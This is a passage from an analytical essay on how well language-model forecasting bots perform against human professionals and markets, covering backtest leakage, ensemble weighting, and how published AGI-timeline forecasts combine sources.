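| October to December 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1 |
| January to March 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
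| April to June 2025 | −20.03 | −28.63 to −11.41 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | |

*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), published on 1 December, gives the latest score as −0.26. If every question were yes-or-no, this would mean that the bots typically gave the actual outcome a probability 0.3% lower, in relative terms, than the professionals did. In the spring 2025 season, it would have been 18% lower.

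If the teams were equally skilled, a gap at least as large as the summer's would appear about 94% of the time (two-sided p = 0.935). But this p-value implies an error range of roughly six points either way, so either team could still be noticeably better. The change from spring to summer was too small to be significant. The improvement between mid-2025 and spring 2026 is much clearer, because the intervals for those two seasons don't overlap.

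Individual professionals still have an edge. They took nine of the top ten places in spring and six in summer, including the top four.

Better models explain only part of the bots' improvement. In mid-2025, a Metaculus bot with a short prompt came second out of 96. In spring 2026, the best such bot came 18th out of 173, behind systems with more elaborate research and aggregation.

Open competitions show a similar trend. A bot from the company Preseen came third in the spring 2026 Metaculus Cup, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*. A season has only about fifty questions, so luck affects the ranking. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) reported that in August bots held five of the top ten places in the summer cup. He also withdrew his view from a year earlier that language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters. He works with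 Preseen, so he isn't neutral.

### Why adding weak members hurts

In summer 2026, a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08 against the professionals, compared with −0.26 for the team of ten. In spring, the best bot alone scored −4.51 and teams of two to ten scored around −2. Scores got worse as teams grew beyond ten bots, then levelled off at around fifty bots.

Combining forecasts helps when the sources are similarly accurate and make different mistakes. Suppose ten good sources each have a typical error of 10 points, twenty weak ones each have a typical error of 20, and the errors of any two sources have a correlation of 0.5. The average of the ten good sources has a typical error of 7.4 points. The average of all thirty has a typical error of 12 points, which is worse than any one of the good sources. In this example, giving the weak sources even a small positive weight increases the error.

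A median limits the effect of a few bad members, but not of a majority of them. Of the 274 bots in the team, 264 were outside the top ten, so they largely determined the median.

The finding that simple averages are hard to beat mostly concerns sources of similar quality, so this result doesn't contradict it. Metaculus could also use hundreds of scored questions to select its ten bots. Anyone who asks twenty models for an AGI date has no comparable set of scored questions for choosing among them, although results on short-range questions can help exclude clearly weak models.

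### Why backtests mislead

A backtest asks a model to forecast past events as if they had not happened yet. Researchers get results immediately, but the answer can leak through the model's training text, its search tool or the choice of questions.

The simplest remedy is to tell the model to ignore anything it learned after a certain date. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, using nine models and 477 questions from Metaculus tournaments. Without the instruction, models did much better on questions that had resolved before their training data ended than on later ones. The instruction closed 48% of that gap overall, ranging from 33% for politics and geopolitics to 91% for business questions.

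A difference in difficulty between the earlier and later questions is an unlikely explanation, given how two models compared on the same questions. On questions about the last quarter of 2024, DeepSeek-V3.2, which had training data from after the events, scored 0.136 (lower is better), while GPT-5.1, whose data ended in September 2024, scored 0.204. On questions too recent for either model to have seen the answer, DeepSeek did slightly worse, scoring 0.23 against GPT-5.1's 0.21.

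Reading a model's reasoning does not reliably reveal the problem. Li and colleagues found no reference to later events in 98.8% of the reasoning from models trained specifically to reason, yet these models had a larger remaining gap than the others (0.097 compared with 0.067).

Even partial leakage makes a language model look considerably more accurate than it is. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (Zhang and Stadie, 2026) models leaked information as moving a forecast some fraction w of the way toward the outcome. This multiplies the error by 1 − w and the Brier score by (1 − w)². Suppose a language model would have given 40% to an event that happened, for a score of 0.36. Leakage that moves the forecast halfway to the outcome, to 70%, cuts the score to 0.09, which is three-quarters of the largest possible improvement.

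Researchers often look for leakage, where a model has seen the outcomes in its training data, by comparing its scores before and after its training cutoff. Zhang and Stadie applied this kind of check to five leading models, using only questions that had resolved after the models' cutoffs, and it still indicated leakage in four. A model has more relevant background for events soon after its cutoff than for later ones, so its score declines with time even if nothing has leaked. Zhang and Stadie recommend comparing the model with another whose training data ended before the tested events, or looking for a sudden jump in error at the cutoff. With these methods, they found no significant leakage at the tested cutoffs in five models that the usual check would have flagged.

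Search tools can also leak later information, because web pages change after their listed publication date. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) gives a subtler example, in which a date-restricted search returned an article about the mechanics of the Electoral College that was relevant only because of the events of 6 January 2021. Careful filtering can keep the effect small. Alur and colleagues estimate that about 1.65% of their search results revealed later information, and removing every suspicious case changed the Brier score only from 0.1159 to 0.1161.

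Choosing test questions is a particular problem for AI milestones. Suppose a researcher in 2026 builds a backtest from resolved questions of the form "Will AI do this before 2030?" The backtest can include only milestones that AI has already reached, because nobody can confirm a No until 2030. A model that always predicts fast progress would get a perfect score. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* recommends using only questions for which every possible answer could already be confirmed.

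ForecastBench and FutureEval avoid leaked outcomes by collecting forecasts in advance, so their results deserve more weight than any backtest.

### From short-range questions to AGI dates

Most of this evidence comes from forecasts that look only weeks or months ahead. FutureEval's spring questions all resolved between January and May 2026. In *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters*, Lu (2025) found that OpenAI's o3 still did worse than experts on questions that took an average of 38 days to resolve. ForecastBench includes questions about periods of up to ten years, but its first human round was in July 2024, so none of its ten-year forecasts has reached its end date.

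Short-range scores barely distinguish forecasters who disagree strongly about the long run. Suppose one forecaster gives an AI breakthrough a 1% chance each month and another gives it 0.3%. Their forecasts of a breakthrough within three months are 3% and 0.9%. If the first is right, their expected Brier scores differ by only 0.0004, far too little to detect with a few hundred questions. Over ten years, the same monthly rates imply probabilities of 70% and 30%, and the expected scores differ by 0.16.

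About two-thirds of the yes-or-no questions in the spring season resolved No, and Metaculus's standard prompt includes a reminder to give extra weight to the status quo. When models forecast AGI dates, this could reinforce the habit of expecting little change that Sempere warned about in human forecasters.

An AGI forecast also requires a probability distribution over arrival dates, whereas ForecastBench has so far asked only yes-or-no questions. FutureEval includes numerical questions, and the bot team beat the professionals on these by 3.47 points in spring. There were only 27 such questions, so the result is weak evidence that models can produce good distributions.

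*The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 19 November 2026) describes abilities that researchers have yet to test properly. One is conditional forecasting, such as estimating the chance of a market crash if a certain party wins an election. The Forecasting Research Institute tested this about a year earlier and found that models did significantly worse than on ordinary questions. Experts told Alexander that models were probably still behind top superforecasters on conditional questions, and a new benchmark was in preparation.

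The AI Impacts and LEAP dates both depend on assumptions about the future, so a model has to handle such assumptions correctly before anyone can pool its AGI forecast with these surveys. It also needs this skill to build a forecast from scenarios. For example, a model might give a 30% chance that governments restrict AI training, with a 20% chance of AGI by 2035 if they do and 60% if they don't. The overall chance of AGI by 2035 is then 0.3 × 20% + 0.7 × 60% = 48%, and an error in either conditional probability changes it.

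Alexander also asks whether models can make causal forecasts. AGI might be less likely by 2035 in worlds where governments restrict training, either because the restrictions slow research or because they tend to follow a disaster that would have slowed it anyway. A conditional forecast doesn't separate these explanations. The institute is studying the problem with Freeciv, a strategy game in which researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and see what happens.

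Alexander writes that both human and AI superforecasters have underestimated AI progress every year. In the summer of 2026, for example, they gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem that year. If this pattern holds, a model's matching superforecasters on other subjects is weak evidence that its AGI dates are accurate, because it could share their bias.

Leakage can also affect AGI questions, because a model may see other people's forecasts in its training text or through search, even though the answer itself can't leak before AGI arrives. Good Judgment describes a Financial Times test on interest-rate decisions in which an AI system matched the market. In explaining one forecast, the system wrote that it had "relied heavily on market-based trackers".

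Combining forecasts from several language models adds limited information because the models tend to make similar errors. Li, Li and Cong found that the squared errors of their six models had an average correlation of 0.62 on the later questions. If errors about AGI dates were equally correlated, ten models would provide about as much information as one and a half independent ones. The correlation for AGI dates could be higher or lower, since four of the six models came from one company and none of the questions concerned events decades away.

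A developer can block forecasting sites from a model's searches, as Alur and colleagues did with prediction markets in several tests. Comparing the model's AGI forecasts with and without access to those sites would show how much it relies on current prices. The influence of AGI timelines in its training text is harder to remove. Telling the model to ignore them probably wouldn't be enough, because such instructions worked poorly in tests by Li, Wang and colleagues.

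## Experiments that combine people, markets and models

The evidence for combining different kinds of sources comes from elections, epidemics, geopolitics and other subjects where outcomes are known quickly. Under the Brier score, a linear pool always does at least as well as its members do on average, so beating that average is little evidence that combining different sources helps. A harder test is whether the combination beats its best member, which it has done in some experiments but not in others.

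### People and markets

In *Distilling the Wisdom of Crowds* (2017), Atanasov and colleagues randomly assigned more than 2,400 people to prediction markets or prediction polls and asked them to forecast 261 events over two seasons of a geopolitical tournament. In a prediction poll, people enter probabilities and compete on their Brier scores, alone or in teams. Market prices were more accurate than the simple mean of the poll forecasts in both seasons.

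The result reversed when Atanasov and colleagues processed the forecasts of people working in teams. They gave more weight to recent forecasts and to people with good records, then recalibrated the combined probability. The processed team polls beat the market, with the biggest advantage at the start of long-running questions.

This experiment compared two methods without combining them, but its results matter for anyone pooling a survey with a market. A survey of AI researchers supplies the simple mean, which was less accurate than the market. Metaculus gives more weight to recent forecasts, but the other two steps require scored answers to similar questions, and survey respondents have none on AGI. A follow-up, *Crowd Prediction Systems*, found that the choice of forecasters mattered more than the choice of method. Small crowds of proven forecasters were more accurate than crowds three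 times their size, and this advantage was substantially larger than the difference between polls and markets.

In *Are markets more accurate than polls?*, Dana, Atanasov and colleagues (2019) combined market prices with traders' stated probabilities. Participants in a prediction market on geopolitical events stated their own probability each time they placed an order. The aggregated probabilities were at least as accurate as the prices. Combining the two was significantly more accurate than using prices alone, which Dana and colleagues take as evidence that the prices did not reflect some of what traders believed.

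If a contract costs 60 cents, a trader who believes the probability is 65% and one who believes it is 95% might both buy ten shares, and their orders would affect the price equally. Asking the traders for their probabilities reveals the difference. The gain came from measuring the same people's beliefs in a second way, without adding experts. For AGI contracts, asking traders directly about the event could help more, because prices there also reflect interest rates, payout rules and what a dollar will be worth after AGI.

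### PollyVote

PollyVote is the closest precedent for combining surveys, markets and models. Since 2004 it has forecast each major party's share of the two-party vote in American presidential elections. It first averages forecasts of the same kind, such as polls, betting markets, expert judgments and economic models, and then averages the kinds with equal weights, so a hundred polls together count no more than one betting market. An AGI ensemble could use the same rule to keep fifty runs of a language model from outweighing a single survey.

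The PollyVote team tested the method on the six elections from 1992 to 2012, reconstructing forecasts for the first three, which predated the project. A forecast combining four kinds of source was more accurate on average than any one kind. Combining reduced the error by 16% to 59% compared with the typical individual forecast, depending on what was averaged.

PollyVote was less accurate in the 2016 election. Over the last 100 days of the campaign, its average error was 1.9 percentage points, compared with 2.3 for its components, so combining still helped a little. It correctly forecast that Hillary Clinton would win the popular vote but wrongly forecast that she would win the Electoral College. In 2024 it forecast a narrow popular-vote lead for Kamala Harris, but Donald Trump won the popular vote by about 1.5 points.

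Averaging forecasts reduces error only when some are too high and others too low. Suppose a candidate gets 51% of the vote. Forecasts of 50% and 54% miss by two points on average, but their mean, 52%, misses by only one. Forecasts of 53% and 55% miss by three points on average, and so does their mean. In 2016 most components leaned towards Clinton, so adding another that leaned the same way would not have helped.

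PollyVote can also be checked against only one national result every four years, so its good average over six elections could be partly luck.

### People and statistical models

IARPA, the research agency of the American intelligence services, ran a Hybrid Forecasting Competition in the late 2010s to find out whether people and machines forecast better together. One entry, SAGE, came from a team led by the University of Southern California. Volunteers answering a question about a quantity such as an oil price could see a chart of past values and a statistical model's forecast. SAGE then combined the human and machine forecasts. It gave more weight to recent forecasts and to skilled forecasters, and it corrected for overconfidence.

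In the main test, 1,085 people worked on 398 questions over eight months. The hybrid system was more accurate than a baseline of people who had no machine forecasts. Skilled volunteers who saw the model's output did better than similar forecasters who saw only the historical data. Adding the machine forecasts to the final average also improved accuracy.

These machines mostly extrapolated a series of past values. AGI's arrival has no such series. Benchmark scores do, but extending their trend doesn't establish which score would count as AGI.

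Epidemic forecasters have also combined human and model predictions. Each month from January to June 2021, Thomas McAndrew of Lehigh University and his colleagues asked two crowds of generalist forecasters to predict US Covid cases and deaths two or three weeks ahead. They combined these predictions with those from computational models that research groups were already submitting to a national forecasting hub. The combined forecasts were more accurate than the models alone for cases and about as accurate for deaths.

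A study of Germany and Poland found a similar split between people and models, though it didn't combine their forecasts. Forecasting two weeks ahead, a crowd of researchers and volunteers had 11% less error than an ensemble of models on cases but 26% more on deaths. Deaths follow recorded cases after a fairly regular delay, which suits a computational model, while case numbers depend on how people behave. Weights that suit one of these questions may therefore not suit the other, even though both concern the same disease in the same weeks, and weights fitted to elections or stock prices are even less likely to suit AGI.

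### When a weaker source improves a stronger one

Language models usually enter these experiments as the weaker partner of a crowd or a market, and the linear pool gives an exact condition for when such a partner helps. Let b be the Brier score of the stronger source, a the score of the weaker one, and D the average squared difference between their forecasts. If the weaker source gets weight w, the pool scores

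w × a + (1 − w) × b − w(1 − w) × D

The last term is the reward for disagreement. The best weight for the weaker source is

w = ½ × (1 − (a − b)/D)

When the accuracy gap, a − b, reaches D, this weight falls to zero, and any positive weight makes the pool worse than the stronger source alone. A model that is clearly less accurate than the market can still improve the pool if it disagrees with the market often enough and for good reasons.

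The formula also covers a model that only copies the market, giving the market price plus random noise unrelated to the outcome. Its score is worse than the market's by exactly the average squared noise, which is also D, so the formula gives it zero weight.

### Language models with crowds and prices

*Approaching Human-Level Forecasting with Language Models* (Halawi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes one of the first systems that searched for news before forecasting. The system combined six forecasts from two versions of GPT-4 on questions from five platforms, including Metaculus and Polymarket. It scored 0.179, and the human crowd scored 0.149 (lower is better). Averaging the two, with the crowd weighted four times as heavily, gave a score of 0.146. The researchers chose the weights on separate validation questions, which makes the result more credible.

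The gain is only 0.003, and it depended on search and fine-tuning. Plain GPT-4 without search scored 0.206, and combining it with the crowd gave 0.150, no better than the crowd alone. The fine-tuned model was also not fully independent of the crowd. Halawi and colleagues discarded training examples in which the model's forecast differed from the crowd's by more than 15 points, and set the target to the average of the two forecasts. This was a reasonable way to reduce the risk of overconfidence, but it taught the model to agree with the crowd it was later combined with.

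In *Wisdom of the Silicon Crowd*, Schoenegger, Tuminauskaite and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-4 and Claude 2 to forecast 31 live Metaculus questions, then showed each model the median human forecast and let it revise its own.

| | Before seeing the median | After | Plain average of model and human median |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.17 | 0.14 | 0.13 |
| Claude 2 | 0.22 | 0.15 | 0.14 |

Both models' revised forecasts were significantly more accurate than their first ones, but averaging each model's first forecast with the human median would have been more accurate still. The models moved in the right direction and by roughly sensible amounts, with larger revisions where they had disagreed more with the human median. The table doesn't show whether adding the models' forecasts improved on the human median alone, because it compares the averages only with the revised forecasts.

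Models from that period are now old. A stronger test from 2025 used the AIA Forecaster, described in the previous section. Alur and colleagues took 322 markets on politics, economics and technology that resolved in April and May 2025, each with at least 5,000 contracts traded, and had it forecast each one at five dates, for 1,610 forecasts in all. The market scored 0.111 and the AIA Forecaster 0.126. A regression used to combine the two gave the model about a third of the weight, with a 95% interval from 12% to 47%, and the combination scored 0.106 on forecasts left out of the fit.

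On 76 market questions from ForecastBench, mixing the market price into the AIA Forecaster's forecasts did not improve them. The AIA Forecaster scored 0.075, the market 0.097 and the mixture 0.079. The system had apparently already seen the market price, since it scored 0.085 without it, so mixing the price in again was unlikely to add information.

Both of these tests used events that had already resolved. On the 64 live markets mentioned earlier, the system scored 0.1002 and the market scored 0.1111, too close to tell which forecast better. Alur and colleagues did not report a score for a mixture of the two.

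*ForecastGym* (Tao, Li and Fan, 2026) repeated the four-to-one mixture of 2024 on 150 new questions, collected from Polymarket and Kalshi in September 2026. All were due to close within two weeks and were priced between 10% and 90% at the start. The researchers saved web search results every two days while the questions were open, so that no information could leak from later pages, and removed items that showed the question's own market price. GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash then forecast from the saved evidence. On the 144 questions that had settled, the market beat every mixture.

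| Test | Model | Crowd or market | Weight on model | Mixture | Disagreement, D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halawi and colleagues, 2024 | 0.179 | 0.149 | 20% | 0.146 | 0.056 |
| Alur and colleagues, 2025 | 0.126 | 0.111 | about 33% | 0.106 | 0.044 |
| Tao and colleagues, 2026 | 0.219 | 0.176 | 20% | 0.179 | 0.035 |
| Tao and colleagues, 2026 | 0.219 | 0.176 | 50% | 0.189 | 0.034 |

The last column applies the formula above to the other numbers. In 2024 the gap in accuracy was 0.030 and D was 0.056, so the best weight was about 23%, close to the 20% estimated from the validation questions. In 2026 the gap of 0.043 was larger than D, so no positive weight would have helped. The models were further behind the market than in the earlier tests, and their forecasts differed from it less.

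The experiment did not reproduce the gain from 2024. But the four-to-one mixture's loss of 0.003 is only about one standard error with 144 questions, so it doesn't prove that giving the models a small weight does harm. The equal mixture's loss of 0.013 is stronger evidence of harm, at about two standard errors.

Tao and colleagues also used simpler systems than the bots that have caught up with professional forecasters. Each model made a single request per forecast and could not choose its own searches. The models were as well calibrated as the market but only half as good at separating events that happened from events that didn't. Recalibration can't fix that, because the models lacked information. For the forecasts that trailed the market most, an automated review attributed nearly three times as much of the gap to public facts missing from the models' evidence as to facts the models had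 misread.

Changing the search provider moved Gemini's score by up to 0.043, while the four models differed by only 0.027. Any two providers returned almost entirely different pages for the same question. Running one good model with two search providers may therefore add more variety to an ensemble than running two models with the same provider.

*Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026) averaged the forecasts of several models on 208 Manifold questions and scored 0.266, slightly worse than always answering 50%. The final market price scored 0.098. That price reflected later news, but even the price on the date each model's training data ended was far more accurate than the model. In contrast, *Forecasting Future Language* (2026) improved on market prices by mixing in a model's forecasts. Its questions asked whether executives would use certain words on a company's earnings call, and the model could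 read relevant text first. This is close to an ideal task for a language model, and the test was an offline replay of past markets.

### The copier line

If a model has seen the market price, its forecast might be that price with small changes. In August 2026 Dominus, the pseudonymous analyst of ForecastBench's data, calculated the score an entrant would get by submitting the given price unchanged, and called this the copier line. Dominus also compared 527 entries, each with at least 50 resolved market questions, with the market. After adjusting for the number of tests, 442 were significantly worse and none was significantly better.

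Two entries came close to beating the market by a statistically significant margin. Cassi AI's system beat it by 0.0220 on the Brier score (one-sided p = 0.004), and the superforecasters' median beat it by 0.0173 (p = 0.017). Either result would look convincing alone, but among 527 entries a few will do well by luck. Dominus therefore applied the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which limits the expected share of false discoveries to 5%. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/527, the second smallest with twice that, and so on. Cassi's p-value would have passed only if some forty other entries had done about as well.

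The procedure's result depends on Dominus's choice to test entries that beat the market separately from those that lost to it. A single two-sided test over all 527 entries would have counted both Cassi and the superforecasters as discoveries, because the hundreds of clear losers raise the threshold to about 4%. Separate tests are better here, since with a 5% error rate among some 444 discoveries, both winners could be flukes. Dominus also points out that other people had singled out these two entries before the analysis, which is a fair reason to consider their uncorrected p-values. The evidence that they beat the market is suggestive, and the lack of discoveries in the separate test does not show that no entry can beat it.

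ForecastBench shows entrants a market price from ten days before the deadline, but the test compared their forecasts with the price on the deadline itself. The deadline price was more accurate, scoring 0.0767 across 3,175 questions against 0.0843 for the earlier price (lower is better). The essay's opening claim that no entrant beat "the price they were handed" is therefore too strong, because entrants were compared with a more accurate price than the one they were given. By Dominus's own count, 69 of the 273 entries on the public leaderboard scored better than they would have by copying the price they were shown, though this count includes no significance test.

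The Forecasting Research Institute told Dominus that it uses the more recent price because entrants have tools of their own. This is reasonable, since an entrant with a search tool could look up the current price, so one who beat the older price may only have found a newer one. Nine forecast sets correlated with the market price at more than 0.99, and one anonymous system in the top thirty was within half a percentage point of the price on 67% of questions. Entrants don't publish their prompts, so the data aren't enough to tell whether they copied the price or reached similar forecasts independently.

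The institute ran a cleaner experiment with its own baseline models, testing them on the same questions with and without the market price. Without the price they scored 51.5 on the benchmark's index, where always answering 50% scores 50. With it they scored 68.1, but copying the price unchanged would have scored 70.9. Nearly all of their gain over always answering 50% therefore came from the price, and their changes to it made the forecasts slightly worse. Seeing the market price also helped Gemini in one of Tao and colleagues' tests. It moved its forecasts about halfway to the price, which improved its score by 0.018 but left it 0.010 behind the market.

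A model that is less accurate than the market can still improve a forecast that combines the two. Some of the 442 entries mostly repeat the market price, so they are useless in a mixture, but others that do worse than the market reach their answers independently and can add information. Dominus did not test mixtures. ForecastBench publishes the forecasts, so anyone could calculate D and the best weight for each entry.

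The model should forecast without seeing the market price, and the two should be combined afterwards. If a model that has seen the price moves its forecast halfway towards it, an equal average of the model and the market gives the market 75% of the weight instead of the intended 50%. The same applies to Metaculus medians and published surveys of AGI dates.

### What AGI dates lack

All these experiments had resolved questions on which to measure the gain from mixing, and the gains were small enough to need a lot of them. Take the four-to-one mixture of 2024. Its effect on the Brier score varied from question to question with a standard deviation of roughly

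2 × 0.2 × √0.056 × √0.149 = 0.037

Here 0.2 is the model's weight, √0.056 is its typical disagreement with the crowd, and √0.149 is the crowd's typical error. Detecting an average gain of 0.003 at two standard errors takes about (2 × 0.037/0.003)², or 600, separate questions. Detecting the AIA Forecaster's larger gain would take about 400, but its 1,610 forecasts covered only 322 markets. The question of when AGI will arrive has only one outcome, which won't be known until AGI arrives.

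These experiments also tested only short-range forecasts. The epidemic crowds forecast two or three weeks ahead, ForecastGym's questions closed within two weeks, and the whole IARPA test lasted eight months. Much of a market's advantage on such questions comes from prices reflecting news before a model's search tool finds it. On questions that take ten or thirty years to resolve, there is little decisive news, and contracts on AGI are thinly traded and tie up money. The best weight for the crowd or market on these questions might be much lower than the two-thirds or more that worked best in the tests, but no experiment has measured it.

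Finally, both members of each mixture forecast the same outcome, such as a vote share or a weekly death count, and everyone could agree on what had happened. The sources for an AGI date define the event differently, as a passed test, a company announcement or a majority vote of a panel. When two of them disagree by twenty years, some of that disagreement would remain even if both had perfect foresight, and the formula for D would wrongly count it as useful variety.

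## Published forecasts that combine several sources on AGI dates

No published forecast seems to combine prediction markets, expert surveys and language models into one AGI date by a stated rule. Existing combinations are narrower. One dashboard merges several prediction platforms, a literature review weights ten forecasts by how much a team trusted each one, and a forecasting group combines three of its own extrapolations. None of their AGI dates has been scored for accuracy, so for now readers can judge these forecasts only by their inputs and by how much the date changes when an input changes.

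### Averaging questions about different events

Goodheart Labs' AGI Timelines Dashboard combines questions from Metaculus, Manifold and Kalshi. On 23 May 2026 its forecast for AGI was 2031, with an 80% interval from 2027 to 2043, according to *Timeline* (2026), a running list of AGI predictions. *Timeline* warns that the dashboard mixes differently worded questions, including markets on Turing tests, and gives neither the weights nor the pooling rule. The forecast has probably moved earlier since then, because Metaculus's median date for general AI fell by almost three years between June and December.

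The dashboard's interval looks narrow compared with the forecasts it probably draws on. It left a 10% chance for everything after 2043. In June, Metaculus forecasters gave a 25% chance that general AI would arrive after June 2041. The headline of Manifold's *AGI When?* implied about an 83% chance of "2049 or later".

A simple average of published estimates shows roughly how much a combined forecast depends on the choice of questions. In May and June 2026, the central estimates were June 2028 for weakly general AI, February 2033 for general AI and 2046 for *AGI When?* (treated here as mid-2046).

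| Questions in the average | Average date |
|---|---|
| All three | Early 2036 |
| Without *AGI When?* | Late 2030 |
| Without general AI | Mid-2037 |
| Without weakly general AI | Late 2039 |

Dropping one of the three questions moves the average date by between one and a half and five years. Dropping *AGI When?* moves it most, and that question's headline date had jumped by ten years that spring for reasons that had little to do with AI. With its March date of 2036, the average of all three would have been late 2032. The dashboard's date of 2031 is much earlier than the actual three-way average, so it probably handles the Manifold market differently.

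Kalshi's prices have to be combined as probabilities rather than median dates, because its OpenAI contract stays below 50%. Linear interpolation between the Metaculus quartiles gives a chance of arrival before 2030 of about 60% for weakly general AI and 30% for general AI. Averaging these with Kalshi's 44% for an announcement by OpenAI gives 45%. Using Kalshi's 71% for an announcement by any company instead raises the average to 54%. Whether the combined median falls before 2030 therefore depends on whose announcement counts, although some of the difference may arise because the two Kalshi prices are two months apart.

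### Weights based on trust

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, weighted its sources more carefully. Its literature review, which uses forecasts from around 2022, separates five explicit models from five sets of human judgments. Staff members estimated the probability that each model's assumptions were essentially accurate and that each human source was well calibrated. Epoch AI averaged these estimates to get the weights, then combined the models with a linear pool and the human forecasts with the geometric mean of odds.

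| Source | Weight | By 2050 | By 2100 | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological anchors | 50% | 47% | 78% | 2052 |
| Semi-informative priors | 28% | 11% | 20% | After 2100 |
| Phase transitions | 16% | 8% | 21% | After 2100 |
| Insights-based model | 3% | 8% | 15% | After 3000 |
| Whole brain emulation | 3% | 25% | 88% | 2064 |
| **Pool of models** | | 27% | 54% | 2089 |
| Samotsvety forecasting team | 40% | 60% | 89% | 2043 |
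| Metaculus, October 2022 | 23% | 63% | 83% | 2039 |
| Ajeya Cotra | 17% | 60% | 97% | 2040 |
| Holden Karnofsky | 12% | 44% | 67% | 2060 |
| AI Impacts survey, 2022 | 8% | 40% | 74% | 2059 |
| **Pool of judgments** | | 57% | 88% | 2045 |

Cotra's biological anchors model, one of the two with the most weight, starts from the amount of computation it took to produce human intelligence in nature. Estimates of that amount range from 10²⁴ operations (the low end for one human lifetime) to 10⁵² (the high end for evolution). The model then estimates when a developer could afford that much computing power, given trends in hardware prices, algorithms and spending.

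Tom Davidson's semi-informative priors are based on treating AI research since 1956 as a run of failed attempts, without considering the technology itself. He starts from Laplace's rule of succession, under which the chance of success on the next attempt after n failures is 1/(n + 2). With one attempt a year from 1956 to 2022, that gives 1/69, or about 1.4%, for 2023. Laplace's rule would also have given researchers an absurd 50% chance of success in their first year, so Davidson uses a family of related rules with a lower starting chance. The remaining models extrapolate the rate of major insights, use the frequency of past shifts to much faster economic growth, or estimate when someone could simulate a whole human brain.

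The pool of models depends heavily on one model, biological anchors. Recalculating the pool from the rounded figures in the table gives probabilities of 29% by 2050 and 51% by 2100, close to the published values. Without biological anchors, the probabilities fall to 11% and 24%, and the median moves from late this century to after 2100. Without semi-informative priors, they rise to 36% and 63%.

The staff also disagreed about the weights. One respondent gave biological anchors 42% and another gave them 83%. The first person's weights imply a 46% chance by 2100 and the second's imply 69%.

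Epoch AI warns that the result depends even more on the pooling rule than on the weights. For example, the insights-based model has only 3% of the weight, so it can hardly change a linear pool's probability of AGI by 2050. But its median is after 3000, so under quantile averaging the combined median would be at least 27 years later than if the model's median were 2100 (0.03 × 900 years). The linear pool is the better choice here, since the staff's weights are roughly the probabilities that each model is right.

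The pool of judgments changes much less when a source is removed. Removing Samotsvety, which has the largest weight, lowers the chance by 2050 only from 57% to 55%. But the sources overlap. Samotsvety chose its members partly for their results on Metaculus, Cotra's personal forecast grew out of her own model, and Karnofsky drew on several of the models in the other half of the table. Epoch AI thinks most of the human forecasters were relying on recent progress in machine learning and trends in research inputs. If so, removing one forecast leaves the shared evidence, and any shared error, in the pool.

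The sources also forecast different targets. The AI Impacts survey covers every task, Metaculus uses its four tests, and Samotsvety uses an adversarial Turing test against a top-5% human with access to experts. Epoch AI says readers should be extra cautious about the totals for this reason. The inputs are also out of date. The Metaculus median of 2039 is almost nine years later than the median recorded in December 2026.

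The Samotsvety row combines forecasts that eight members of the team gave in early 2023. Epoch AI fitted a gamma curve to each person's answers and combined the curves by the geometric mean of odds. This gave a 28% chance by 2030, a median of 2043, and a 90% chance by 2104. These numbers differ slightly from the aggregates that Samotsvety published.

In a comment on *Update to Samotsvety AGI timelines*, a reader argued for averaging on a logarithmic scale of years instead, because a forecaster is about as likely to be wrong by a factor of two in either direction. The reader fitted a simple formula to the team's estimates:

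P(AGI by year y) = ½ log₁₀(y − 2022) − 0.15

It gives 30% by 2030 and a median of 2042, nearly the same as Epoch AI's curve. The two are further apart by 2100, at 80% and 89%. The method has little effect on the median when eight people broadly agree, but it still affects the tail, where few of them gave direct answers.

### Trend models adjusted by hand

The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, builds its forecasts from trends and then lets each author override the result. It mainly forecasts the arrival of the Automated Coder, an AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. This milestone comes before the project's version of AGI, Top-Expert-Dominating AI, which is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. A later stage of the project's model estimates the time between the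 two.

The project's December 2025 model extrapolated METR's time horizon, the length of software tasks that AI can complete. The current doubling time came from trend data, but the horizon that an Automated Coder would need was a guess. Daniel Kokotajlo's median guess was one year of work at 80% success, while Eli Lifland's was 125 years.

In April 2026, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. Lifland's moved from early 2032 to mid-2030, according to AI Productivity (2026), which names a new version of METR's benchmark among the reasons. When a reader asked why the two authors still differed, the AI Futures Project changed Kokotajlo's settings to Lifland's one at a time. A doubling time of 4.5 months instead of 4 moved the date from June to October 2028. Then also requiring a horizon of 125 years,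 a number that nobody can measure, moved it to December 2029.

By January 2026, the project's website had switched its default settings from Lifland's to Kokotajlo's to reduce public confusion, according to Longterm Wiki's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*. The two authors' medians were then more than two years apart, so visitors who kept the defaults would have seen an earlier date without any new evidence.

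The blogger titotal had criticised the *AI 2027* version of the model in 2025, partly for assuming that each doubling of the time horizon might be faster than the last. The assumption has a large effect. Suppose AI can do four-hour tasks and the next doubling takes four months. If each later doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, the horizon reaches a working year (2,000 hours) after 24 months and 125 working years after 33 months. It becomes infinite after 4/0.1 = 40 months, whatever its starting length. With a constant doubling time, it would reach one working year after 36 months and 125 working years after 64 months.

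Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, concede that the time-horizon method has "huge weaknesses", including that there may be no finite horizon that corresponds to an Automated Coder. In August they added two other ways to set the target. One extrapolates the revenue of the leading AI company, which has grown tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale that combines many benchmarks. The other, which gets the most weight, extrapolates coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at AI companies. The model combines the three results using weights that each author sets individually.

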